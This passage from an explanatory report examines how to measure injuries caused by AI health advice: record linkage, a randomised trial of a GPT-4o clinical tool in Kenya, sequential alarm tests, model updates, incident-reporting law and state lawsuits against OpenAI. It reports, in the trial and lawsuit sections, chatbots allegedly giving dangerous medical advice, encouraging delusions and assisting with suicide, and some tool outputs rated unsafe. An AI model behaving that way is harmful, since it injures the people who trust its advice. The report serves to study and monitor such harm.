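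| Follow-up studies | What people did, what happened to them, and a comparison group | Almost any information from after the conversation |

The developer's logs can fill some of these gaps. The doctors in the bromide case could not verify the exchange, but logs record the exact advice and when the user received it, unless the user has deleted the conversation. They rarely show whether the user followed the advice, whereas a pharmacy record at least shows that a patient collected the drug.

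### Linking conversations to health records

With users' consent, researchers could link conversations to medical records and look for injuries after particular kinds of advice. OpenAI already lets adults in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT, but it presents this as a way to personalise answers, so a safety study would need separate consent.

Monitoring would also have to cover ordinary conversations, because when OpenAI tested a separate health space within ChatGPT, more than 70% of its early users' health conversations took place outside that space. OpenAI deletes synced records within 30 days after a user disconnects the account, so researchers could miss an injury that appears later. A parent's record would also not show what happened to a child who received the wrong dose.

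Even complete records would not show whether the advice caused an injury, because people often ask health questions when something is already wrong. Users who ask about chest pain will have more heart attacks in the following week than other users, whatever the chatbot tells them. A fair comparison has to be between people who asked the same question but received different advice.

Researchers can sometimes use the randomness in a language model's answers to detect harm. If the assistant suggests ibuprofen to some people with back pain and paracetamol to others, and only chance determines which, researchers can compare kidney injuries in the two groups much as they would in a trial. The comparison fails if the advice differed because of something the users wrote, such as their age.

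### Randomised and staggered introduction

A health service can create a fair comparison by giving a new assistant to randomly chosen clinics first and to the rest six months later. The number of people needed depends on how common the injury already is. For an 80% chance of detecting one extra injury per 10,000 people, the formula used earlier to compare two error rates gives about 94,000 people in each group if the injury normally affects 1 in 100,000, and about 1.6 million if it normally affects 1 in 1,000. Randomising whole clinics raises these numbers, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

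*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured patients' outcomes at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool analysed what the officer entered during a visit and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

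Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them. Physicians who did not know which group a patient belonged to then decided whether the treatment had failed. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

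The trial was much less informative about severe harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for this comparison ran from 70% lower odds with AI to 94% higher. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. By the rule of three, zero cases among the AI group's 4,693 patients puts an upper bound of about 1 in 1,560 on the rate of severe harm caused by the tool. If the tool seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 patients, a group that size would still have a 63% chance of having no cases.

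Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference does not show equal safety. They report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The medication assistant receives that many questions in less than a day, but its developer would struggle to follow up by telephone with everyone who asked.

The trial also recorded what officers did with the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. They rated 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified, which suggests officers often disregarded sound advice.

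An earlier study at the same clinic network was more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an almost identical tool, and physicians who rated the care found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when officers had it. Outcomes in the trial did not clearly improve, perhaps because many patients recover whatever treatment they get. Neither study is strong evidence about a chatbot that people use alone, because the tool advised an officer rather than the patient. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency care.

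### Following up the people most at risk

Developers can follow up more efficiently by focusing on people whose questions match a pattern of risk. Suppose the medication assistant's developer is worried about people over 70 taking ibuprofen. It could contact users who said they were over 70 and were advised to take ibuprofen, then ask a week later what they took and whether they needed medical care. People of the same age who were advised to take paracetamol would be the comparison group.

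If 1 in 500 people in the high-risk group suffers an injury, following 2,000 of them a week would reveal about four injuries each week. If the rate among all users is 1 in 50,000, following 2,000 random users a week would reveal about one injury every 25 weeks. But a survey misses the worst outcomes, hospitalization and death, unless researchers also check medical records or contact relatives.

This design is acceptable only while the danger is uncertain. If an expert finds that the assistant told a parent to give a child a lethal dose, the developer has to warn the parent at once rather than wait to see what happens.

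### Looking at the data every week

A developer who wants to catch harm early will check the data repeatedly, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated weekly for a year on accumulating data, has about a 32% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem. One simple version measures how much better the data fit a doubled injury rate than a normal one:

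likelihood ratio = 2^*c* × e^(−μ)

Here *c* is the number of injuries so far, and μ is the number expected at the normal rate. If the rate is normal, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the developer checks it.

Suppose the linked records of consenting users normally show two overdose admissions a week. An alarm goes off when the total number of admissions so far is at least 20 times as likely under a doubled rate as under the normal rate. This requires at least 8 admissions after one week, 16 after four weeks or 34 after ten. If the advice has doubled the rate, the alarm will typically go off after four or five weeks. US vaccine-safety researchers have used related tests on regularly updated health records since the 2000s.

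The test depends on an accurate estimate of how many admissions to expect. More people take paracetamol in the flu season, for instance, so overdoses may rise every winter even if the assistant's advice is perfect. An alarm is therefore a reason to read the admitted patients' conversations with the assistant before blaming it.

### What a model update does to the count

A drug stays the same for years, but developers may replace a model within months. Because injuries can also take months to appear, the evidence about one version may be complete only after another has replaced it. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. OpenAI responded to one lawsuit over medical advice by saying that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health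 disclaimers*. Outcomes from the old model cannot confirm this, though it may well be true.

An update does not make all the old data useless, because harm depends on both what the assistant recommends and what that recommendation does to people:

expected harm per question = Σ (share of answers that give advice *a*) × (average harm to a person who receives advice *a*)

The first factor can change with every update, but the developer can measure it again before release by asking the new version a sample of old questions. The second depends mostly on the drug and the people who take it, so the developer can still use data from earlier versions.

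Suppose the old version recommended ibuprofen in 10% of its answers about back pain, and 1 in 20,000 people who received this advice suffered kidney failure. That is one case per 200,000 questions. If the new version recommends ibuprofen in 30% of its answers, the developer can expect three cases per 200,000 questions, and can correct the advice before anyone is injured.

This calculation fails for a new kind of advice that has no earlier outcomes. It can also be wrong when a new version of the assistant persuades more people to follow the same advice, or when different people start using the assistant. The developer can check for a change in persuasiveness by keeping a random tenth of users on the old version for a few weeks and comparing what the two groups do.

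### Duties to report incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, starting on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment delays sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

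Those rules now take effect in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then. Even afterwards, it may not cover a general chatbot, because the listed uses include triage of emergency patients but not everyday questions about medicines.

The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. Their providers already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The July amendments did not delay existing obligations for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

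In the Commission's view, Article 73 applies even when an AI system causes an injury only indirectly, such as through an incorrect medical analysis, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. But companies can report only the incidents they learn about. If 5 of 100 harmed users contact the developer, a developer that complies perfectly will still report only five cases.

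The United States has no general federal duty to report injuries caused by AI advice. Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days, but whether a chatbot is a device depends largely on its intended use. ChatGPT's terms of service state that people should not use it for diagnosis or treatment. California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but it defines these as events such as losing control of a model or a disaster with many victims, so one child's overdose would not normally qualify.

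### What the state lawsuits reveal about frequency

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse it of making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The alleged harms include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. Because the states filed under consumer protection laws, they don't have to establish how many answers in a million were dangerous to argue that OpenAI misled people.

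The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of injuries. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states coordinated their cases, share lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. A case is more likely to reach court when the harm was severe and somebody saved the conversation. Many injuries may never lead to a lawsuit, and the ones that do are not a random sample.

Other official figures have the same gaps. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June, says ChatGPT has "millions" of users in the state, which doesn't show how many were harmed. In December 2025, attorneys general wrote to several AI companies about at least six deaths allegedly involving chatbots, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Dividing six by the number of users would not give a death rate, because nobody knows how many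 deaths the letter left out or whether chatbots caused those it included.

OpenAI's response does not give a rate either. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But that group would include a teenager looking for information about a drug dose, whether the answer was correct or lethal.

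Lawsuits are more useful for establishing what happened in individual cases. The Winters complaint quotes the chatbot's words from hours before the emergency, and courts can order a company to hand over conversations and internal safety data. If a court ordered OpenAI to provide a random sample of medical conversations, physicians could review it to estimate the error rate. To estimate how often people were injured, they would also need to find out what happened to the users afterwards.
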